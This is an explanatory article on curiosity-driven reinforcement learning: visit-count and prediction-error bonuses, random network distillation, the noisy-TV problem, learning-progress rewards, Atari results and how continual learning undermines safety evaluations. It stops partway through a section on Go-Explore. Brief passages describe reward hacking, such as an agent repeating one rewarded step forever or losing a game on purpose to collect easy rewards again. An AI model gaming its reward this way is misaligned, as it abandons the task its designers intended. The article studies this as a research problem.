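# Curiosity, open-ended learning and AI systems that keep learning after release

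## What is intrinsic motivation, and where does training normally end?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results (the *reward*), and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. People usually write the reward for one task, such as winning at backgammon, and stop training when the program does the task well enough. Under *intrinsic motivation*, the program instead computes a reward from its own experience, for example from how badly it predicted what it has just observed. This reward doesn't depend on a task, so there is no obvious point at which to stop training. That fits poorly with how companies now build and release AI systems, since they normally finish training a system before people start using it.

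### The reinforcement learning loop

The learner is an *agent*, a program that observes a situation, acts, and observes what follows. After every action it also receives a reward, which may be zero. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) says the reward comes from a "critic", which only scores what the agent did, rather than a "teacher", which would supply the right answer. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the *policy*, now usually a neural network, and learning means changing that rule.

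Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, meaning the total reward over the future, with later rewards usually counting for less. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula, which written out is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1, and E is the average over all the runs that the policy π might produce.

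As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. It starts each run on square 1 and can step left or right. Reaching the weak battery on square 0 gives a reward of 0.2, and reaching the charger on square 5 gives a reward of 1. Either one ends the run, and all other steps give no reward. With γ at 0.9, stepping left gives a return of 0.2. Stepping right all the way takes four moves, so the reward of 1 is discounted to 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going right is the better policy, but the robot can learn this only by reaching the charger at least once.

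Random stepping reaches the charger in one run out of five, so the robot will probably find the battery first. Suppose it does, and its policy comes to point left on every square. It can now *exploit* what it has learned and take the 0.2 every time, or *explore* other actions, which loses reward whenever the known option was already the best. A simple compromise is to follow the policy on most steps and act at random on, say, a tenth of them. The robot then steps right only 5% of the time. The charger is four squares away, and the odds of four steps right in a row are about one in 160,000.

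### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

Longer tasks make this much worse. If a door opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent that chooses at random will open it about once in a million tries (one in 2²⁰). With 30 choices, it would succeed about once in a billion. Failures don't help the agent learn, because the reward is zero whether it went wrong at the first choice or the last. If a lamp lit up after each correct choice, an agent that remembered the answers would open the door after at most 20 mistakes.

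Researchers call a reward *sparse* when an agent acting at random almost never finds it. Barto notes that much of reinforcement learning is about learning efficiently when reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. One common remedy is for the agent to learn to predict its own return and to treat a rise in the prediction as a reward. The agent is then rewarded for steps towards the goal before it gets there. But it has to learn these predictions from the rewards it receives, so the remedy doesn't help an agent that has never reached the goal and has only received rewards of zero.

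People can fill the gap by writing extra rewards for intermediate steps. In *The Playground Experiment* (2004), Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues objected that this does not extend to a robot that should eventually perform thousands of tasks, because someone would have to design a reward and a series of easier versions for each task.

Extra rewards can also lead to *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designers meant to reward. For example, if the agent earned a small reward each time the lamp lit up, it might repeat the first correct choice forever and never open the door.

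### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

The battery, the charger and the door all supply *extrinsic* reward, which is a score from outside the agent for success at a task. An *intrinsic* reward is a score that the agent computes from its own experience. Suppose each correct choice on the way to the door leads into a room the agent has not seen before, and each wrong one leads back to the start. An agent rewarded for new observations would receive a reward in each new room, long before the door opened, and nobody would have to work out in advance which rooms mattered.

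The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from psychology. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing it because it leads to a separable outcome. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, uses the example of a child's homework to show that extrinsic motives can also come from inside a person. A child who works to avoid being punished by their parents has an extrinsic motive that comes from outside. A child who works to get a dream job later has a wholly internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Of the children in the example, only one who works because they enjoy the maths problem is intrinsically motivated.

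Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation are harder to tell apart in machines. Barto points out that the "agent" in reinforcement learning theory is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The critic that generates an animal's rewards is in its nervous system, so in that sense even the reward for food is internal. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore define an intrinsic reward by what it measures. It must depend on comparing pieces of information (is this new, surprising, complex?), regardless of what the information is about, which rules out a reward for keeping a battery full. Belikov uses a looser test: the reward must depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment. A battery reading would seem to pass, so the two definitions do not quite agree. Singh, Lewis and colleagues called the whole subject "murky" in *Intrinsically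 Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), and it is still not entirely clear.

In practice, the more useful distinction is whether a reward changes as the agent learns. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* treats extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment. For example, a robot gets the same reward for reaching its charger on the thousandth visit as on the first. A reward for novelty fades as the robot gets to know a new room, so it moves on to explore something else. The learning procedure can stay the same for both kinds of reward, so researchers could add curiosity to existing algorithms without inventing a separate system.

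### From psychology to curious machines

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. Animals repeatedly behaved in ways that didn't fit this theory. Barto reviews findings that rats crossed electrified grids to explore new places and that Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without a food reward. One could add a "curiosity drive" to Hull's list, but exploring has no end point in the way that hunger ends with a meal, and in 1959 Robert White argued that the addition would stretch the idea of a drive beyond recognition.

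Daniel Berlyne argued that a situation is worth exploring because of properties such as novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He held that moderate amounts are the most attractive, because familiar things are boring and wholly unfamiliar ones are confusing. In a 1957 experiment consistent with this view, William Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway with striped walls, which made one loop look more complex to a running rat than the other. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the complex one, while rats that first preferred the complex loop rarely switched. The rats' preferred level of complexity apparently rose with experience.

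*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) uses much the same idea. Its agent had a controller, which chose actions, and a world model, which predicted their results. In an earlier design, Schmidhuber had rewarded the controller whenever the world model was wrong. That works until the agent meets something random, where the predictions never improve and the agent keeps getting rewarded. The new design therefore rewarded improvement in the predictions rather than error. In an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random, the world model's errors on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test used one small world and a weak baseline, but it showed that an agent could learn faster by choosing its own training data.

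Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan applied the principle to developmental robotics, a field that models robot learning on child development. For the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and one it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, and three simple sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It was rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions improved. In a typical run, it first moved at random, then mostly looked around, then bit and bashed with little regard for where the toys were. Next it began to aim at the toys, though it often used the wrong action. In the last phase it bit the bitable toy and bashed the other, sometimes 30 times as often as under random action, although no one had programmed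 either behavior as a goal. The team drew the boundaries between phases themselves, and the sequence was never exactly the same in any two runs.

In the same year, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, examined whether an agent could build up reusable skills in this way. Its simulated playroom had a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. The shortest route described to the monkey's cry takes 14 steps, including switching the light on to find the right block and off again afterwards. The agent received intrinsic reward when the light or sound changed in a way it had failed to predict, and it stored a separate skill for bringing about each such change. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank, which the paper calls getting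 "bored", and the agent moved on to harder events. By the time it reached the monkey, it already had most of the skills it needed and learned the rest relatively quickly. It could now replace the long sequence of actions with a short sequence of known skills, which random search at the 20-choice door cannot do. However, the researchers had decided beforehand that changes in light and sound were the interesting events, and in a less tidy world, deciding which events are interesting is a large part of the problem.

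### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

None of these experiments needed a fixed point at which learning ended, because no one was waiting to use the result. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the settled routine for commercial AI as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers use large amounts of data to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers inside its neural network, and then fix them in place. Evaluators test this *frozen model* for dangerous abilities and check whether it refuses harmful requests, and then the company releases it. People may use it for months without its weights changing. Meanwhile, the developers collect feedback, train and test a successor, and replace the old model.

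Freezing a model's weights matters because people then use the same model that evaluators tested. Some legislation depends on this too. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, observes that some approaches to regulation treat a model as a finished product. A frozen model can still look up notes about a user or read a document without changing its weights. Anyone who finds a harmful stored document can delete it, but there is no comparably reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

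The boundary between training and use can be unclear, because a system may keep learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months in this example, the programmers are using a model that no evaluator has seen. Actual products had moved some way in this direction by late 2025. According to Wilf-Townsend, Cursor was then updating the model behind its Tab coding assistant several times a day.

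A system may act on the real world while it is still being trained. An agent that practises in a simulated playroom can't break anything outside it, and the robot dog could at worst have damaged a toy. But if a language model learns to use the web by practising on live websites, its mistakes affect other people's computers, and an evaluation done after training can't prevent them.

### Intrinsic motivation, open-endedness and continual learning

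A household robot that rewarded itself for learning, kept finding new skills to learn, and went on doing so for years in its owner's kitchen would combine intrinsic motivation, open-endedness and continual learning. Many researchers would like to build such a system, so the three terms often get mixed up, but they mean different things. Intrinsic motivation is about where the reward comes from. Open-endedness is about what a system produces, and whether its products stay both novel and learnable to an observer. Continual learning is about when learning happens, which is throughout the system's working life, whether in its context, its stored memory or its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe learning in context and in stored memory as already widely used, and learning in weights as still a matter of research.

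Intrinsic motivation, continual learning and open-endedness can each exist without the others. Schmidhuber's agent had an intrinsic reward, but its world had only 100 states, so it would eventually have had nothing left to learn, and he could have stopped its learning at any time. CodeBot learns continually, but its reward is programmers' approval, which is extrinsic, and it may never do anything except complete code. Biological evolution is probably the best example of open-endedness alone. Plants have kept evolving new forms for hundreds of millions of years with no reward for curiosity and little or no learning within a single plant's lifetime.

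## How does an agent reward itself for curiosity?

A reinforcement learning agent acts on curiosity by adding a *bonus* to its ordinary reward after every action. Researchers have computed this bonus from how often the agent has been somewhere before, how badly it predicted what it saw, or how much it learned. The main difficulty, which led Schmidhuber to change his design, is that many bonuses stay high for random events, such as static on a television screen.

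### Adding a bonus to the reward

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus matters.

The robot in the six-square corridor had settled for the battery, worth 0.2, and had never reached the charger, worth 1. Suppose the bonus for stepping onto a square is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the robot has been there, and this bonus is multiplied by β = 0.5. On the hundredth visit to the battery, the bonus is 0.1, so the robot receives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If a random step then takes it to square 2 for the first time, the bonus is 1 and the robot receives 0.5. It starts to prefer stepping right, receives the same reward for its first visits to squares 3 and 4, and then reaches the charger.

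By the hundredth visit to square 2, the same step earns only 0.05, although nothing in the corridor has changed. The fading helps because once the bonuses are small, the extrinsic reward determines what the robot does, and the robot keeps going to the charger. But it also makes learning harder, because the agent estimates each action's return from past rewards, and those estimates are too high as soon as the bonus falls. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) consider this difficulty unavoidable. They kept the scale of the rewards steadier by dividing them by a running estimate of how much the returns varied. When they combined the bonus with extrinsic reward in a few games, they gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 without tuning it, and left the best balance as an open question.

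A second complication is that an agent can lose a game and start again. Suppose a player attempts a difficult jump towards a secret room. If the agent counts no rewards after "game over", the jump looks too risky, even though losing only means replaying a familiar beginning. This is a reason to count bonuses from later games too. But if points also counted across games, an agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and repeat. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, therefore had the agent estimate its future bonuses and future points separately, then add the two. Only the estimate of points stopped at game over. They had expected separate estimates to help even when both stopped at game over, but found no benefit in that case.

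An agent can also combine several bonuses. Belikov argues that different intrinsic rewards could make up for one another's weaknesses. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, combined a novelty bonus with a language model's rating of each new situation, but they ran each method only three times and got mixed results.

### Counting visits

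The corridor robot used the oldest and simplest kind of bonus, which depends on the number of visits N(s) to a situation s:

rⁱ = 1 / √N(s)

A bonus of 1/√N is 1 after the first visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly follows how much the agent still doesn't know. A bonus of 1/N would fall to 0.01 after a hundred visits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that bonuses shrinking this fast can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

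Counting works in a corridor with six squares but not for a robot with a camera, which will almost never see exactly the same image twice. Nearly every count would be zero, so the robot would treat a slightly different view of its own charger as completely new.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which they derived from a density model, a program that learns how probable each image is, given the images so far. The agent asks the model for the probability of the current image, ρ, lets the model learn from that image, and then asks again, which gives a slightly higher probability, ρ′. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n, where n is the total number of images, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Treating both N and n as unknown and solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

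N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an image has appeared 4 times in 100, ρ is 0.04, ρ′ is 5/101 (about 0.0495), and the pseudo-count is exactly 4, which matches the real count. If an image has never appeared but resembles many others, its probability might rise only from 0.02 to 0.022. Its pseudo-count is then about 10, and the agent gets a small bonus. For a very strange image, the probability might jump from 0.0001 to 0.01, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.01 and a large bonus.

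Bellemare and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and rose with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at the starting point about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, but the starting point correctly had the higher one.

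### Predicting what happens next

Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to test the agent's predictions. A *forward model* takes the current observation and the agent's action and predicts the next observation. The bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and what the agent then observes. Schmidhuber's earliest curious agent worked like this. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, still traces curiosity rewards to the errors of a model that can learn.

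If the observations are images, predicting every pixel is difficult and often pointless. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. They wanted the agent to predict only what it can control, such as its own position, and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

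Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* does this with three neural networks:

1. An encoder, written φ, compresses each observation into a short list of numbers called *features*. In their experiments an observation was four small greyscale frames, or 7,056 pixel values, and the encoder reduced it to 288 features.
2. An *inverse model* looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together on this task.
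3. A forward model takes the features before the action, together with the action itself, and predicts the features after it.

The bonus is the forward model's error, where φ̂ is the prediction, φ(s′) holds the actual features of the next observation s′, and η is a scaling factor:

rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars mean that the agent squares the difference for each feature and adds up the results.

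The inverse model selects the features. The position of a leaf doesn't help it predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to record it. The inverse model also rules out a trivial solution. An encoder that turned every image into a row of zeros would make the forward model's predictions perfect, but the inverse model could then never identify the action. The large-scale study points out that the features may leave out something important because the agent can't immediately affect it.

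In that study, Burda and colleagues compared several kinds of features on agents that received no extrinsic reward. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. A fixed encoder with random weights was almost as good as one trained with an inverse model, which did better in only 55% of the Atari games. This is probably because a learned encoder keeps changing during training, so the forward model's targets change too, and the bonus shifts even when the agent's knowledge doesn't. The learned features did seem to carry over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

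### Imitating a random network

In the other 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues gave up predicting the future altogether. Their method, *random network distillation*, uses two networks that both receive the current observation x. The *target* network, f, has random weights that never change, so its output is meaningless but always the same for the same image. The *predictor* network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that output. The bonus is its remaining error:

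rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor becomes accurate on images like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others, so a large error suggests that the observation is new. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more of them, so the error worked like a rough visit count.

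In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every image, including those the agent has never seen, and the bonus would then disappear everywhere. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far.

Random network distillation has fewer sources of misleading error than a forward model. A prediction can be wrong because the network has had too little training data, the outcome is random, the network lacks necessary information or is too simple, or training has failed to find a good solution. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. In random network distillation, the right answer is a fixed function of the image, so randomness and missing information don't cause errors, and the predictor can be large enough to represent that function. The method also takes little computation, since the agent only has to run each observation through the networks once.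 *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonuses more consistent.

### The noisy television problem

Suppose a screen in one room shows a new coin flip at every step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If a forward model predicts the value p, its average squared error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

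The best prediction for the coin is 0.5, and even that has an error of 0.25 on every flip. A machine in the next room follows a complicated rule. The model's error there starts at 0.40 and halves with each visit. The table compares the error with *learning progress*, the fall in error since the previous visit.

| Visit | Coin screen: error | Coin screen: progress | Machine: error | Machine: progress |
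|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

From the second visit onwards, an agent rewarded for prediction error earns more from the coin screen, so it goes back and stays there. An agent rewarded for learning progress earns nothing from the coin and keeps studying the machine until it has learned the rule. If the model had begun by predicting 0.9 for the coin, its average error would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.25, and the agent would have earned a total of 0.16 before the reward stopped.

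Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen it in their games, so they built a test for it in the large-scale study. Their agent started in the first room of a simulated nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 only if it reached the furthest room. It never got there without curiosity, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features from an inverse model, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently.

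The same thing can happen without a television. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues also tested an agent with a forward model on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in a version that sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so its prediction error never went away.

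The inverse model can filter out irrelevant changes, such as those in the leaves, but it didn't protect the agent in the maze because the agent could change the television's picture with a remote control. When the picture changes, the inverse model can infer that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to record the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in games with an extra action that filled the screen with random photographs, and found that agents using inverse-model features were vulnerable to it.

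Agents using random network distillation were vulnerable too. They would soon stop getting a bonus for watching a screen with only two pictures, because the predictor quickly learns the right output for both. But if the screen can show thousands of pictures, most of them are new to the predictor, and the bonus lasts much longer. Visit counts have the same weakness whenever the picture is part of what the agent counts.

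### Information gain and disagreement

The direct solution is to reward the agent for what an observation teaches it. *Information gain* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works:

rⁱ = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here in bits. Suppose an agent finds a button and thinks it equally likely that the button always turns on a lamp or never does. The agent learns which is true from one press, gaining one bit, and gains nothing from further presses. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, it gains zero bits from another flip.

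Surprise can't distinguish these two cases. The agent gives a probability of one half to the lamp coming on and one half to heads, so every outcome carries one bit of surprise. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) that, for an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly, average surprise equals information gain plus the randomness in the environment. Here, the one bit is all information gain for the button and all randomness for the coin.

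But an agent can compute information gain exactly only if it tracks the probability of every possible version of its environment. Researchers approximate this with Bayesian neural networks or similar statistical models. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. Hou and colleagues describe these methods as appealing in theory but computationally demanding and hard to extend to images.

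A substitute that takes less computation is to train several forward models and measure how much they disagree. In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed using the variance of the models' predictions as the bonus. If five models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the coin screen, the variance is 0.08. After enough flips they all predict 0.5, the variance falls to zero, and the agent can move on. The drawback is that the agent has to train and run every model.

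In practice this gives only partial protection. Hou and colleagues tested it on a simulated car in a valley, dividing the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counting how many the agent visited. Without noise, agents using either the disagreement bonus or prediction error with inverse-model features visited 91% of the cells. When they added an action that replaced the observation with random numbers, coverage fell to 61% with disagreement and 13% with inverse-model features. Coverage with disagreement probably fell because the models need many samples of the noise before their predictions agree.

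### Learning progress

Learning progress also avoids the coin screen, and needs only one forward model. If e(n) is the model's error on some event after n observations, the reward is

rⁱ = e(n) − e(n + 1)

Schmidhuber's 1991 agent and the robot dog on the playmat both used versions of this idea. In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner published a fuller account of a system that groups similar situations together and compares the recent average error in each group with an earlier average. Averaging matters because single errors go up and down by chance. But with images and large networks, repeatedly measuring how much a model has improved takes a lot of computation. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this, which is partly why they used prediction error.

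An agent can be rewarded for learning something false if it takes the shortcut of measuring its model's error on a single observation before and after training on it. Suppose the model gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and training raises the prediction to 0.6. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent gets a reward of 0.09, even though its average error on future flips has risen from 0.25 to 0.26.

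In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this shortcut against other bonuses in a world of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in one half had a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every pixel was randomly set to black or white, with equal odds, on each visit. Agents started on the edge of the random half and made 35,000 moves, and the researchers then measured the forward model's error on the predictable half. A model that has learned nothing and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

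| How the agent chose its moves | Final error on the predictable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random moves, no bonus | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Bonus using the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the predictable half. Four of the bonuses did worse than no bonus. Random network distillation worked well when given the agent's position but failed when given the picture, so a designer who knows where the noise is can avoid much of the problem. However, the researchers designed this world around the noisy television problem, and random movement is unusually effective in a grid with no walls. The comparison with random movement might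 be quite different in a maze.

### Subtracting the noise

Curiosity-Critic, the best method in the table that didn't know the noise level in advance, starts from the total improvement in a model over its whole training. For each event the agent has seen, this is the error at the time minus the error at the end of training, since all the changes in between cancel out. The agent can't know its final error in advance, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it:

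rⁱ = current error − estimated final error

For the coin, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the machine in the next room, the final error is zero, so the first visit earns the full 0.40. The formula reduces to plain prediction error if the estimate of the final error is set to zero everywhere, and to the one-step shortcut if the estimate is the error after a single update. Bhaskara and Wang argue that it is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn to predict it. In their grid, the critic's estimate for the random half was within 5% of the correct value after about 400 moves. They have not yet tested the method outside this small grid.

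An earlier paper, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a network to predict both the next observation and how much it would vary, then subtracted the predicted variation from its prediction error. This works once the network estimates the noise well, but until then the agent may still favour random events.

Hou and colleagues try to shorten that period with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. A second network estimates the average error the previous version of the forward model would have made in the current situation. The bonus is this estimate minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the second network learns an average, a lucky or unlucky flip affects the bonus less than in the one-step shortcut. In a test with images of digits, the bonus for both predictable and random events reached zero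 after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the earlier method of subtracting noise.

The results in larger environments are promising but less clear. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring explored more than any other method tested when one wall showed static (1,434 places) and when an action brought up random photographs (1,340). Without noise, another method explored slightly more. For the car in the valley, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 67% of the cells with noise, against 61% for disagreement, but its results varied so much over the five runs that this lead could be chance. Without noise it covered 77%, well below the 91% for disagreement, so in that test at least, resisting noise meant exploring less of a predictable world.

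### Curiosity without retraining

All these ways of measuring progress involve retraining a model again and again while the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether *in-context learning* could replace this. A large sequence model, such as a language model, often predicts better as it receives more examples in its input, although its weights stay frozen. To find out what one observation contributed, a program can hide it from the model and see how much worse the predictions become. The bonus they propose for an observation sₜ is

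rⁱ = Σ [ log ρ(later observation | history) − log ρ(later observation | history without sₜ) ]

Here ρ is the probability that the model gives to an observation, and the sum runs over everything the agent observes afterwards.

The paper proves that no practical reward of this kind can match information gain in every environment, because an observation can help with predictions without teaching the agent any general rule. If an agent in a building sees a kitchen door, it can better predict its next view because it will still be near the kitchen. Hiding the door from the model makes the next prediction worse, so the agent earns a reward even if it already knows the whole building.

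The problem disappears when each result depends only on the agent's latest action and a fixed hidden rule, as in a series of separate experiments. In that case, the bonus provably approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer, provided the model's predictions are ideal. The researchers tested this on three tasks, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the normal game, an agent rewarded for surprise did nearly as well as possible. In a noisy version, where one colour secretly scrambled the feedback, that agent did worse than random guessing, while agents rewarded for learning progress still did well.

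The negative result applies to a robot moving through a house, because the robot is not running separate experiments. There are also practical limits. The sequence model had trained on the results of random actions, so its predictions may get worse once an agent acts with a purpose. It can also take in only a limited amount of history. And because the bonus depends on later observations, the researchers computed it only after each episode had ended. An agent that learns continuously in one long life could not do this.

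## How well has curiosity worked on hard exploration problems?

Researchers have tested curiosity mainly on Atari video games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. Between 2015 and 2020, the best scores in that game rose from zero to above the human world record. Curiosity bonuses contributed, but so did better learning algorithms, much longer training and, for the highest score, the ability to reload saved games. In most other Atari games, adding a bonus has made little difference.

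### Why Montezuma's Revenge became the test

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets a program play about 60 Atari 2600 games. The program sees the screen, chooses joystick moves, and gets a reward when the score changes. In many games, random moves soon earn some points.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get through 24 rooms full of traps to finish the first level, and earns the first points by picking up a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to reach the key: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb one more ladder. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning agent that had done well in many other Atari games by 2015, still had 0 points after 200 million frames, about 39 days of non-stop play. Like the robot in the corridor, it explored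 by taking random actions on a small share of its steps.

Burda and colleagues note that an agent playing at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. By 2018, several agents could reliably score about 2,500 without a special exploration method. So an agent may score zero because it never finds the key, or because it finds the key too rarely to learn from it. A better learning algorithm can help with the second problem.

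### First successes, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues added their pseudo-count bonus to a version of DQN. Within 50 million frames, the agent could consistently get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. One run consistently scored 6,600 after 100 million frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. They also changed how the agent estimated its returns, which helped both with and without the bonus. They then tested the bonus with a different learning algorithm on 60 games. The number of games in which the agent failed to do clearly better than random play fell from 15 without the bonus to 10 with it.

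In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge, running many copies of the game in parallel for a total of 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of play. They used *sticky actions*, meaning the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move, so the agent can't just memorise a sequence. The average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 400 with a bonus based on a forward model. In a longer run, one agent visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500.

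The method did much worse when the agent had to plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The player therefore has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for using them. The agent rarely did this, and only by accident. In Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, its average score never rose above zero, and in Private Eye it averaged 8,666, compared with 69,571 for a human.

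### Playing without a score

In the large-scale study of the same year, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no reward for scoring points. They tested 54 environments, including Atari games, Super Mario Bros., 3D mazes and simulated robots. The agents made progress and often scored points, even though they received no signal when a game ended.

The design of the games partly explains this. Dying usually sends the player back to a familiar beginning, so the agent misses out on future bonuses. Staying alive and moving forward brings new scenes and usually points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs keys to open the doors to new rooms. When Burda and colleagues trained an agent on that game using random network distillation, without using the score as a reward, four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agents didn't keep scoring that much, because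 collecting the same objects was no longer new.

Many real tasks don't have this structure. If a robot drops a plate while washing up, nothing sends it back to a familiar starting screen, and the broken plate may well be more novel than a clean one. Even in games, curiosity can encourage behavior that isn't good play. Once agents trained with both game points and a curiosity bonus had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that surviving near danger stayed novel because it was hard to do.

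### Go-Explore and its archive

A bonus that fades can also leave places unexplored. *Go-Explore* (2019) attributes many failures of curiosity to two problems, *detachment* and *derailment*.

Detachment means that the agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose it starts between two long corridors and gets a bonus for each new square. It explores half of the left corridor, happens to turn right in the next game, and spends a long time exploring the right corridor. The agent would still get bonuses in the unexplored half of the left corridor, but it no longer gets them for the squares leading there, and it may have forgotten the way.

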